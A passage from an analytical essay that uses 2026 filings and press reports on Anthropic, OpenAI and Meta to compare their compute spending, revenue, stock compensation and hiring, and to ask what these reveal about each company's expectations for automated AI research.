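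So far, though, Anthropic has erred by buying too little compute. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Because it had fixed its capacity more than a year ahead, revenue per compute dollar rose as customers arrived, and the rise to $2.08 in the second quarter was partly a result of this underbuying. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, about half of its compute bill for the quarter, at prices it describes as significantly higher than those of its multi-year deals. Revenue per compute dollar fell, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Rijo reports that the company attributed the loss to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

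Under the rule Amodei gave Patel, losses come from overestimating demand. Anthropic instead lost money because it underestimated demand and then paid extra to catch up. Although it could have used more compute than it ordered, as Patel argued, Amodei was right about which mistake would be more expensive. Underbuying cost a few billion dollars, while overbuying on the scale they discussed could have bankrupted the company. Neither man's argument settles whether a 50% larger order would have been wise. The filing gives better figures for judging that than the simplified model does.

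Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. The ratio of revenue to compute spending, r, was therefore 6.8 for serving compute and 1.8 for all compute, so an order would break even if the chance of demand was 15% or 55%, respectively. Subtracting cloud companies' commissions and marketing costs raises these thresholds to 18% and 68%. Amodei's simplified model was therefore about right for a lab buying both kinds of compute and too pessimistic for serving alone. An extra order of serving compute would have been worth placing even if Anthropic had thought the demand unlikely.

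### Staff and stock

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Its stock-based compensation was $1.2 billion in 2025, about a sixth of its compute spending. In the first half of 2026, stock-based compensation was $2.2 billion, about a quarter of compute spending and nearly eight times the $286 million of a year earlier. Compute spending grew nearly fourfold over the same period.

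These figures leave out a large part of what staff are owed. Anthropic pays many employees in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), employees receive the shares only if they stay, for four years in most cases, and the registration for the company's public offering takes effect. Under accounting rules, a company records the expense only when it considers such an event probable. In June 2026 Anthropic did not yet consider the offering probable, so it recorded no expense for these units, although employees had been working toward them for some time.

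If the offering had happened on June 30, Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion of expense at once for work already done. Adding that to the first half's $2.2 billion gives $5.1 billion, more than half the compute bill, though some of the $2.9 billion belongs to earlier years. The company expects to record another $23.7 billion of expense on the restricted units over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that is roughly $11 billion a year, compared with compute spending at an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter. The outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise price at the end of June, but that figure reflects the company's success more than its pay policy, because most of the gain came from Anthropic's valuation having risen sharply since it granted them.

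Anthropic's cash salaries are harder to determine. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to salaries and everything else besides compute and stock pay. Total pay that year, including stock, was therefore less than $5.3 billion. Staff now receive $11 billion a year in stock. By the pay test, that is justified if together they make $40 billion of compute a little over a quarter more productive.

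Even at a company that expects a country of geniuses, growth in headcount makes sense if AI makes each engineer somewhat more productive without replacing any. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code, Mint reports, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But Amodei had told Patel that the share of code AI writes is "a very weak criterion", a long way from needing fewer engineers. He put the overall speed-up from AI coding at only 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

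### AI that builds AI

In the November amendment, Anthropic added a warning that, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company has not found any current model to be over the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed an acceleration promptly and might miss one in future. It does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

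A prospectus is in some ways better evidence than an essay, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements in it. But lawyers also fill risk sections with things that might go wrong, and saying that something "may" happen commits the company to very little. The threshold is about the pace of research and doesn't give a date for powerful AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is even vaguer about the last step, in which AI systems build and train their own successors. It calls this step "closing the loop" and dates it "20XX?".

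Thezvi argues that Anthropic's business plan depends on closing the loop, because the company warned investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic's division of compute is consistent with this view. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude, compared with half in Amodei's simplified model. Anthropic kept those chips for itself even though customers were waiting and each dollar of serving compute brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue on average. If the company acts in its own interest, it must value the research at least as highly as the sales it gave up. Any lab that fears falling behind would do some of this, so it isn't proof of a short timeline.

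It does weaken one part of Amodei's defense. The diffusion lag is a reason to limit compute for outside customers, who need time to approve and adopt new tools. But Anthropic needs nobody's approval to use Claude in its own research, as Patel pointed out when he proposed putting the geniuses to work on AI. If the company is close to dramatically faster research, the lag can't explain limiting the compute for that work. Amodei would have to rely instead on diminishing returns, the risk of ruin, or the dangers that led him to call for slower progress in September 2026.

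## OpenAI: dated research goals and a changing compute plan

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company's financial forecasts run to 2030, so we can check whether the revenue, spending and pay it expects reflect the 2028 goal.

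### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI says it met the first goal on time. It did the measuring itself, and its definitions of the intern and the researcher include no pass mark. It wants the researcher planned for 2028 to work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help, which is consistent with the first definition, since an intern works under direction. But an intern is meant to handle tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI also reports that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they presumably need even more help with those longer tasks. The success rates may be too high, because an AI classifier judged the results and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

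Still, by mid-August 2026 the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organization worked. Until June, their total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, more than the average OpenAI employee received in stock in 2025. Running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, but for its heaviest users AI is becoming an expense comparable to pay.

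However, high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Going from an intern to a researcher mostly means taking over that planning, so the growth in agent hours is weak evidence on whether the March 2028 goal is realistic.

OpenAI might also choose to miss its 2028 date for an automated researcher. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when the company announced the intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and it had already paused some training that summer. If it means this, it has to plan for not having an automated researcher in 2028, even if it thinks it could build one.

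### Four totals for one compute plan

In about a year, four different totals for OpenAI's compute plan have become public.

| Total | Date | Period covered | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $1.4 trillion | late 2025 | eight years, to about 2033 | Altman's public total of commitments |
| about $600 billion | February 2026 | to 2030 | target that OpenAI gave investors |
| about $750 billion | earlier in 2026 | to 2030 | press report of the expected cost of compute agreements |
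| about $856 billion | July 2026, published in September | 2026 to 2030 | press report of a company presentation |

None of these is a list of signed contracts and their cancellation terms, like the one Tom's Hardware compiled from Anthropic's filing. OpenAI has filed for a stock-market listing, but the filing is confidential.

The $600 billion figure is less than half of $1.4 trillion, but the two cover different periods. OpenAI presented the February figure of $600 billion as a moderation, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion comes to about $900 billion by the end of 2030. If spending instead grew by 23% a year, the first five years would cost $600 billion, and if it doubled every year, $170 billion. Without the yearly amounts, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI cut its plan in February, restated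 it or even raised it.

The 43% rise from $600 billion to $856 billion is clearer, since both figures cover spending through 2030. But Stan warns that the February figure was for compute and the July figure for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the rise may reflect different definitions. The $750 billion figure covers only compute agreements and comes from 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If it is comparable with the $856 billion, agreements already cover 88% of the plan, and the remaining $106 billion is infrastructure or purchases that OpenAI has not yet agreed to.

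News about capability doesn't seem to explain the revisions. OpenAI gave investors the $600 billion target a month before it raised $122 billion from them. It prepared the July presentation for a computing deal, after a quarter in which its revenue grew only 18% and fell behind Anthropic's for the first time (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That presentation predates both the announcement of OpenAI's research intern and the August evidence about Astra's hacking ability, although the Financial Times published the $856 billion figure only on September 18, twelve days after the announcement. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI showed a moderate number to investors about to put in money and a large one to a company negotiating to supply or share compute.

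Meanwhile the forecast for OpenAI's cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI expects $840 billion of revenue from 2026 through 2030, $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, and $262 billion of other spending. Revenue minus both kinds of spending is exactly −$278 billion, so OpenAI expects to pay the whole $856 billion itself, even if partners put up the buildings first and charge rent. These figures don't support Stan's explanation that the compute total can rise while OpenAI's own burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. If its compute bill rose between May and July, OpenAI must have become more optimistic about revenue or cut its other costs.

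The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than the $25 billion it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to 杨, so most of the overrun came later, mainly from compute agreements and hardware development.

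### Revenue of $50 billion or $70 billion

In September 2026, several outlets put OpenAI's run-rate revenue at about $70 billion. In October, the reported figure fell to $50 billion, although sales had not fallen. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the difference to accounting. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

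Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* gives another account. Investors had estimated OpenAI's annualized sales at $40 billion in August. When they learned that revenue had grown by about 70%, they applied that growth to their own estimate. This gives $68 billion, so the arithmetic works for this account too.

If Mills is right, OpenAI's run rate was about the same as Anthropic's under the same accounting, since Anthropic's was $71 billion at the end of September. If the investors applied a growth rate to the wrong base, the $70 billion figure is meaningless, and Anthropic's run rate was over 40% higher than OpenAI's, before subtracting whatever Anthropic's accounting adds.

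OpenAI's quarterly results support the $50 billion annual revenue rate under its own accounting. Revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, an average annual rate of $40 billion. That was almost 50% more than in the second quarter, so a rate of $50 billion by the end of September is plausible. The $50 billion is also the better figure for the size test, because OpenAI can't buy chips with money that a cloud partner keeps.

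### Is the automated researcher in the forecasts?

OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until around 2030. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), and to reach $350 billion in 2030, according to the July presentation. If both forecasts hold, revenue would grow by an average of 49% a year after 2027. Growth would therefore be much faster in 2027, the last full year before the automated researcher is due, than in the years after the researcher exists.

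OpenAI's $350 billion forecast for 2030 would suit a very successful software company, but it is far more cautious than Amodei's view of the industry. He told Patel it was hard to see how AI companies would fail to earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030. If the industry earned $2 trillion in 2030, OpenAI's share would be about 17%. OpenAI therefore expects either a small share for a company that led the industry until recently, or a much smaller industry than Amodei does.

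Most of the planned spending comes in the later years. OpenAI's revenue and burn imply total spending of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. That leaves $893 billion, or 80% of the $1,118 billion in the July plan, for 2028 through 2030. Burn in those three years would total $193 billion, an average of $64 billion a year, compared with $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. These calculations combine the July total with December figures for 2026 and 2027, and the total may have gone up since.

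An automated researcher would presumably look for ways to run and train models with less compute. If OpenAI had one in March 2028, and by 2029 it made each chip do 25% more work than human researchers alone would have managed, OpenAI could serve the same customers and run the same experiments with 20% less compute. The plan implies compute spending of roughly $230 billion a year from 2028, so the saving would be about $46 billion a year, or some 70% of the average burn. OpenAI might instead keep the chips and do more research, which would leave spending unchanged but should bring in more revenue through better models. A forecast written with confidence in the March 2028 date should therefore show a lower burn or faster revenue growth, but the published figures have revenue growth slowing and the average burn rising.

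That doesn't prove that OpenAI disbelieves its own date. Amodei's argument about slow adoption applies here too. If customers take several years to make use of better AI, most of the money arrives after the forecast ends in 2030, while the extra research spending starts at once. OpenAI may also regard the date as no more than "plausible", the word Altman used. Suppose it expects 2030 revenue of $300 billion without an automated researcher and $600 billion with one. At a one-in-six chance, the average is the $350 billion that it forecasts, and at even odds it is $450 billion. An outsider who doesn't know the $300 billion figure can't calculate the odds from the forecast. And if the forecast describes only the most likely case, an event with a one-in-three chance wouldn't affect it.

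So the forecast is hard to square only with near-certainty about March 2028 combined with a quick effect on sales or costs.

OpenAI does less well on the size test. Over the five years, it expects $840 billion of revenue from $856 billion of compute and infrastructure, so r is 0.98. Even if demand were certain, that revenue wouldn't cover the compute and infrastructure, let alone the other $262 billion of costs. The plan makes sense only if the models and customers that OpenAI pays for by 2030 keep earning money afterward. Many growing companies ask investors to believe something similar, and Anthropic earned only $0.40 per dollar of compute in early 2025. But Anthropic's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is $1.70, so OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on what happens after 2030.

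Serving customers looks better financially than the plan as a whole. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion in revenue between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent $4 billion on compute to serve paying and free users. That is an r of 1.5, which requires a 67% chance of demand. The $4 billion excludes research, staff and marketing.

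OpenAI held over $100 billion at the end of September 2026, according to 杨. If it burned $15 billion in the last quarter and then the $40 billion forecast for 2027, it would start 2028 with about $45 billion, enough for about eight months at the average burn rate after 2027. The Financial Times also reported that the money OpenAI raised in March could be gone in 2028. OpenAI will therefore need new capital within months of its target date for the automated researcher. Raising it should be easy if the system arrives on time, but if the system is late, OpenAI will have to explain the delay to investors.

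Raising money is already difficult. OpenAI is trying to close a reduced round of $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has given investors more time, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The major agencies have not given it a credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (CNA, 2026). Some experts cited by Tom's Hardware suspect that OpenAI feared how the stock market would value its losses. A company confident of meeting its March 2028 goal would be reluctant to sell shares now, before their price jumps. But $20 billion buys only 1.6% of OpenAI at this valuation, so even a confident company might sell for another few months of financial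 safety.

### Average pay and the compute bill

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That comes to $6 billion, or 46.2% of the year's revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* compares that share with 32.6% at Palantir, 14.6% at Alphabet, 5.9% at Meta and an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. Per employee, OpenAI paid about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public.

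A typical employee may get much less than the $1.5 million average, since a few very large grants can raise it a lot. Pay as a share of revenue is also a poor measure of OpenAI's generosity, because its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion was small relative to its ambitions and it was hiring for the company it expected to become.

The newer figures fit that explanation. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, or about $13.5 billion including stock pay. The difference matches the $2.6 billion of stock pay that a Wall Street Journal source gave for the quarter, according to Kommersant. Stock pay fell from 46% of revenue to 26%, although it rose to an annual rate of $10.4 billion. Average stock pay per employee would be the same as in 2025 if the staff had grown to about 6,900.

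OpenAI spends far more on compute than on stock pay. Its third-quarter revenue and adjusted loss imply costs of $20.9 billion before stock pay. If compute made up 77% of that, its share of spending in the five-year plan, it cost about $16 billion, roughly six times as much as the stock. The 77% is only a rough guide to any one quarter. By the pay test, OpenAI's shares are worth granting if employees together make its compute about 16% more productive, while Anthropic's require a gain of a little over 25%. OpenAI's higher average pay in 2025 is therefore not evidence that it has shorter timelines than Anthropic. It may just have more chips for each employee to manage.

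Stock pay also uses no cash, so it doesn't add to the $278 billion burn. Existing shareholders bear the cost instead, giving up about 0.8% of the company each year at $10.4 billion in annual stock pay and a $1.25 trillion valuation. That's a modest price for keeping the people who decide how to use $856 billion of compute.

OpenAI's planned pay after 2028 is more relevant to its date. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI employee stock pay hits record $1.5 million average* (December 2025) reported that internal data projected stock costs would rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030, as the company dropped the usual wait before new employees' shares start to vest. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter reporting the figure secondhand, and the figure could be misread as a total of $3 billion a year. OpenAI's stock costs were almost that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which rules out that reading.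 Adding $3 billion a year to 2025's $6 billion gives $9 billion in 2026, a little below the current pace, and $21 billion in 2030.

On this path OpenAI would spend 40% more on stock pay in 2030 than in 2028, the year it plans to have an automated AI researcher. That increase would be surprising if OpenAI expected AI to replace its researchers, although many employees work in sales, products and infrastructure, and researchers who direct thousands of agents may be worth more than those who write their own code. At $21 billion, stock pay would be 6% of forecast revenue, the same as the average for the 18 technology companies. Like the revenue forecast, this would suit a very successful but otherwise ordinary technology company.

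### Advertising, devices and a billion free users

People who doubt OpenAI's dates often point to its products. ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026, although Altman had earlier called advertising an undesirable last resort, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI is also developing a consumer device. Critics ask why a company that expects an automated researcher in little more than a year would devote managers' attention, engineers and chips to ads and gadgets, when a system that could speed up all AI research would be worth far more. In their view, OpenAI has chosen the products of a company that expects to compete with Google and Apple for a long time.

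OpenAI replies that revenue pays for compute and that it commits capital in stages as demand appears. Its plan to 2030 supports the first claim, since revenue of $840 billion would cover 98% of compute and infrastructure costs, leaving investors to pay for nearly everything else. Whatever a lab believes about the technology, it can't build anything in 2028 if it can't fund its compute up to then.

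Advertising contributes very little to this so far. OpenAI said in August that it was heading toward $1 billion a year, which would cover about eight days of the 2026 cash burn. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter, 8.5% of its weekly users. Advertising earns less than a dollar a year on each of the other 1.1 billion or so. OpenAI would need to earn about $37 on each to cover the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027. The company expects advertising to raise its margins, though PYMNTS says the results so far are unclear.

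But the number of free users is the best argument for advertising. OpenAI serves them anyway, at a cost included in Epoch's $4 billion, and ads recover some of that cost without needing much more compute. Ads are a poor choice only if OpenAI would do better to stop serving free users and give the chips to researchers. That might be true if an automated researcher were close and short of compute, because the chips would then be more useful in research than in a chatbot that earns a dollar per user. OpenAI has kept serving free users, which implies that it values having a billion users highly. They may become paying customers. They would also be a ready market for whatever an automated researcher helped to build, a reason that fits short timelines quite well.

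The consumer device is harder to defend in this way. It adds to costs now and will need years of sales to repay them. 杨 lists it beside Jalapeno, OpenAI's own AI chip, among the projects behind the company's hardware spending. The chip is useful under any timeline because it could make compute cheaper. The device would help if AI assistants become so capable that people want to talk to them all day and OpenAI doesn't want Apple or Google to control access to them. It could also become obsolete soon after launch if AI advances as quickly as OpenAI hopes. The size of the device budget would show how seriously to take the project, but OpenAI has not published it.

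OpenAI's recent results also make it look less like a consumer company than its critics assume. Its president, Greg Brockman, says that most of its revenue now comes from business customers. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company has cut the prices of its latest models to win more of these customers from Anthropic. In the same quarter, Anthropic was paying extra for short-term compute because customers wanted more than it could serve. Cutting prices makes sense for a company with spare compute, so OpenAI probably had more to spare than Anthropic, as one would expect after it ordered more aggressively.

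OpenAI's revised 2026 forecasts bear on the second part of its reply, that it commits capital as demand appears. It now expects revenue of $35 billion, about 16% more than in an earlier forecast, which must have been close to $30 billion. Its forecast for the year's cash burn rose from $25 billion to $45 billion. Forecast total spending therefore rose 45%, from about $55 billion to $80 billion, while forecast revenue rose by about $5 billion. Some of the extra spending must be preparation for 2027, when OpenAI expects revenue to triple. But that means committing capital to a forecast, which Amodei refused to do on the scale Patel proposed, and OpenAI would lose the money if the customers came a year late.

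## Meta: the largest pay offers and no fixed date

If customers come a year later than OpenAI expects, it will need new investors. Meta could absorb the same delay because it earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter from advertising. Zuckerberg also has no target year. According to Spider's Web's *Zuckerberg woli spalić miliardy, niż zostać w tyle* (2025), he talks about superintelligence rather than AGI, meaning a system that can improve itself and solve problems people can't. Outsiders have to infer how soon he expects it from Meta's pay offers, its capital spending and his comments about the danger of being late.

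### Which pay figures Meta disputes

Meta began its hiring campaign in June 2025 because it had fallen behind. Its Llama 4 model had received a lukewarm response, and Zuckerberg decided that the company was not on course to reach the frontier, according to his interview with Alex Heath in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He wanted the smallest possible team of the best people. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collected most of the offers that newspapers had reported by August. Fortune (2025) reported the $300 million maximum, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025) gave the total for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's AI models team.

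| Recruit | Reported offer | Length | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Deitke | $250 million, up to $100 million of it in the first year | four years | Meta declined to comment |
| Ruoming Pang | $200 million | several years | Meta declined to comment |
| Top researchers, unnamed | up to $300 million | four years | none reported |
| Andrew Tulloch | up to $1.5 billion | at least six years | Meta: "inaccurate and ridiculous" |
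| Three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office | $100 million signing bonus | paid on joining | one of the three: "fake news" |

Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta in October 2025 on terms that neither side has published, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. Meta also disputed Altman's claim that it was offering OpenAI's staff $100 million signing bonuses. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest in suggesting that everyone got such an offer. "The market's hot. It's not that hot," he said, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. Bosworth was disputing how many people got such offers, which doesn't rule out a few very large ones.

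Excluding the two figures that drew specific denials, the best-documented offers are worth roughly $60 million to $75 million a year for four years. Most of the money is in stock, so the packages would be worth less if Meta's share price fell.

### Fifty researchers and $145 billion of capex

Meta's capex, including repayments on leases that work like loans, was $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, more than in the two previous years combined. In October 2025 it told investors that infrastructure would be the largest cause of rising costs in 2026 and pay, particularly for AI talent, the second-largest, according to The Independent's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

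Suppose Meta employs 50 star researchers at $75 million a year each. Together they cost $3.75 billion a year, about 2.6% of $145 billion in compute. By the pay test, they are worth hiring if they make that compute 2.6% more productive, or about 0.05% per researcher.

This calculation makes Meta's pay look easier to justify than it is, because chips and buildings bought in 2026 will last for years, and a year's pay should be compared with a year's use of them. The researchers also can't improve all of Meta's compute, since roughly half of it probably serves recommender systems. The table assumes that everything Meta bought from 2024 to 2026 lasts five years, and it excludes electricity and older equipment.

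| Compute that the 50 researchers improve | Value per year, billions of dollars | Gain that repays $3.75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2026's capex | 145 | 2.6% |
| One year's use of 2024–2026 capex | 51 | 7.3% |
| Half of that, leaving out recommendations | 26 | 15% |

A 15% gain is a lot to expect from 50 people, since OpenAI needs about the same gain from its entire staff to justify their stock pay. Meta also invested almost $15 billion in Scale AI, a data company, in the deal that brought in Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new team. Counting all of that as a hiring cost spread over four years doubles the bill and raises the required gain to 29%. The true figure is lower because Meta also got 49% of Scale AI for the money.

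The required gain also shrinks as Meta spends more. Wachter and Wachter estimate Meta's 2027 capex at $195 billion, although the company has given no figure. Adding that to the last row, with 2026 at $140 billion, lowers the required gain from 15% to about 8%. The pay Meta agreed to in 2025 would then apply to nearly twice as much compute, without any change in Meta's researchers or its view of AGI.

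Competition from a much smaller lab could also have pushed pay this high. A 1% improvement in Anthropic's compute was worth $73 million in 2025, close to the $75 million assumed here. Justifying Tulloch's disputed package of $250 million a year would have required a 3.4% improvement at Anthropic. If the report was accurate, Meta was either bidding against a larger company or paying for something besides research, such as a reputation that would attract other recruits.

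Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, made a case for these salaries without mentioning compute. Meta earned $62.4 billion in profit in 2024, and he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that someone who could raise such a figure by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. The gain would be $6.24 billion, so even a hire with a one-in-sixty chance of achieving it would, on average, be worth the $100 million. But Goldfarb said it wasn't obvious whether these people were overpaid or underpaid, since nobody knows how transformational AI will be.

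### Zuckerberg on timing, 2025 to 2026

In spring 2025 Zuckerberg gave a dated forecast, but only for programming. Patel summed it up in the headline of his interview, *Mark Zuckerberg — Meta's AGI Plan*, as AI writing most of Meta's code in 18 months, or by about autumn 2026.

On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg presented his plan for "personal superintelligence" on Instagram. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, found the pitch underwhelming. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI improving itself. When Heath asked what he meant, he described an agent, built on Llama 4, that had improved parts of Facebook's algorithm. He said some of its changes would have earned a mid-level engineer a promotion, but they were still a low percentage of Meta's improvements overall. This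 is useful automation, but it is far from a system that designs its own successor.

Zuckerberg's best-known remark on timing comes from the same interview, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025), the first episode of the Access podcast, released on September 18, 2025. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes the remark at length. Zuckerberg said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. He said that if superintelligence was possible in three years and a company had built for five, it would be out of position for the most important technology in history. Three years from the episode's release is September 2028, but he was giving an example and put no odds on either date.

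He also said that an AI bubble was "quite possible" and compared the data centers to railroads and the fiber-optic cables of the dot-com years. Spider's Web reports that he didn't expect a sudden jump in capability, because the time it takes to build data centers would keep progress gradual.

By early 2026 Meta's executives were "super optimistic" about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, and worried that the company would adapt too slowly. On July 2, 2026 Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not "really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months, according to The Straits Times' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026). He still expected more significant benefits from Meta's AI spending within three to six months. Because his earlier expectations were very high, he may still have been more optimistic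 in July than when he spoke to Heath.

In September 2026, the month in which Amodei called for slower progress, Zuckerberg took nearly the opposite position. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*, he called it "quite dangerous" for rival labs to hold back advanced models and said he worried much more about a small number of labs controlling something so capable. He was talking about access to the models, and a lab could train more slowly and still release everything it built. But Meta has just spent heavily to catch up and would lose from either kind of restraint, so his position is in its interest whatever he expects of the technology.

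### Why being late can cost more than overspending

Zuckerberg's September 2025 remark is an argument from asymmetric losses. When one mistake is much worse than another, it can be sensible to guard against the worse one even if it is unlikely.

Suppose Meta is deciding whether to spend an extra $200 billion to be ready for superintelligence in three years instead of five. If superintelligence comes early, the extra capacity saves Meta from a loss of L billion dollars, after paying for the capacity. If it doesn't, Meta wastes the $200 billion. Write q for the chance that it comes early. On average the spending pays when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × 200, or

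q > 200/(200 + L).

If overbuilding and building too slowly would each cost Meta $200 billion, building fast is justified only if Meta thinks early superintelligence is at least 50% likely. If building too slowly would cost $1 trillion, 17% is enough. Zuckerberg said only that the risk of building too slowly was higher, so we can infer that his probability is above his threshold, but not what either number is.

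Meta's market value gives some idea of L. In March 2026, when it was about $1.5 trillion, Meta granted options to six senior executives, not including Zuckerberg. Zillman (2026) reports in *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if they hit goals* that each executive would unlock up to $625.6 million if the company's value reached $9 trillion by 2031. That requires growth of 43% a year for five years, and an analysis Zillman cites found that such packages rarely produce the returns they are meant to encourage. The target is weak evidence of what Meta's board expects, but it shows how large a gain the board can imagine, and missing it would mean forgoing $7.5 trillion.

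The extra capacity also helps only if Meta's researchers build something good with it. In October 2026, Zuckerberg recalled asking Wang, "You sure this is going to work?" when Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion the year before. Wang could not promise that it would, and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeatedly warned about the cost of failure, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. If the lab has a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of early superintelligence has to be three times as high to justify the same spending as it would if success were certain.

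But Meta would not waste the whole $200 billion. If chips last five years and superintelligence comes two years later than Meta prepared for, the chips will have lost about two-fifths of their useful life. In the meantime, Meta can use them to improve its advertising. The last column assumes that Meta recovers half the money.

| Cost of being late | Chance needed if the lab is sure to succeed | If the lab has a one-in-three chance | One-in-three chance, half the money recovered |
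|---|---|---|---|
| $750 billion (half of Meta's value) | 21% | 63% | 35% |
| $1.5 trillion (all of it) | 12% | 35% | 19% |
| $7.5 trillion (missing the executives' target) | 3% | 8% | 4% |

Someone who thinks early superintelligence has a 10% chance could justify the spending using the figures in the bottom row, while someone who thinks it has a 60% chance might reject the spending using those in the top row. Meta's spending therefore doesn't show that Zuckerberg thinks early superintelligence is likely. If the prize is large enough, the argument would justify almost any amount of spending at almost any odds, which is a reason to distrust it as a guide to how much to build.

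Meta's finances limit its spending, even though the argument sets no limit. Its operations generated $32.8 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, so $200 billion is about six quarters' worth. Misspending that much would have cost more than all the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026. Zuckerberg and Amodei could give the same odds of powerful AI by 2028 and still buy very different amounts of compute, because Meta can survive overspending and Anthropic might not.

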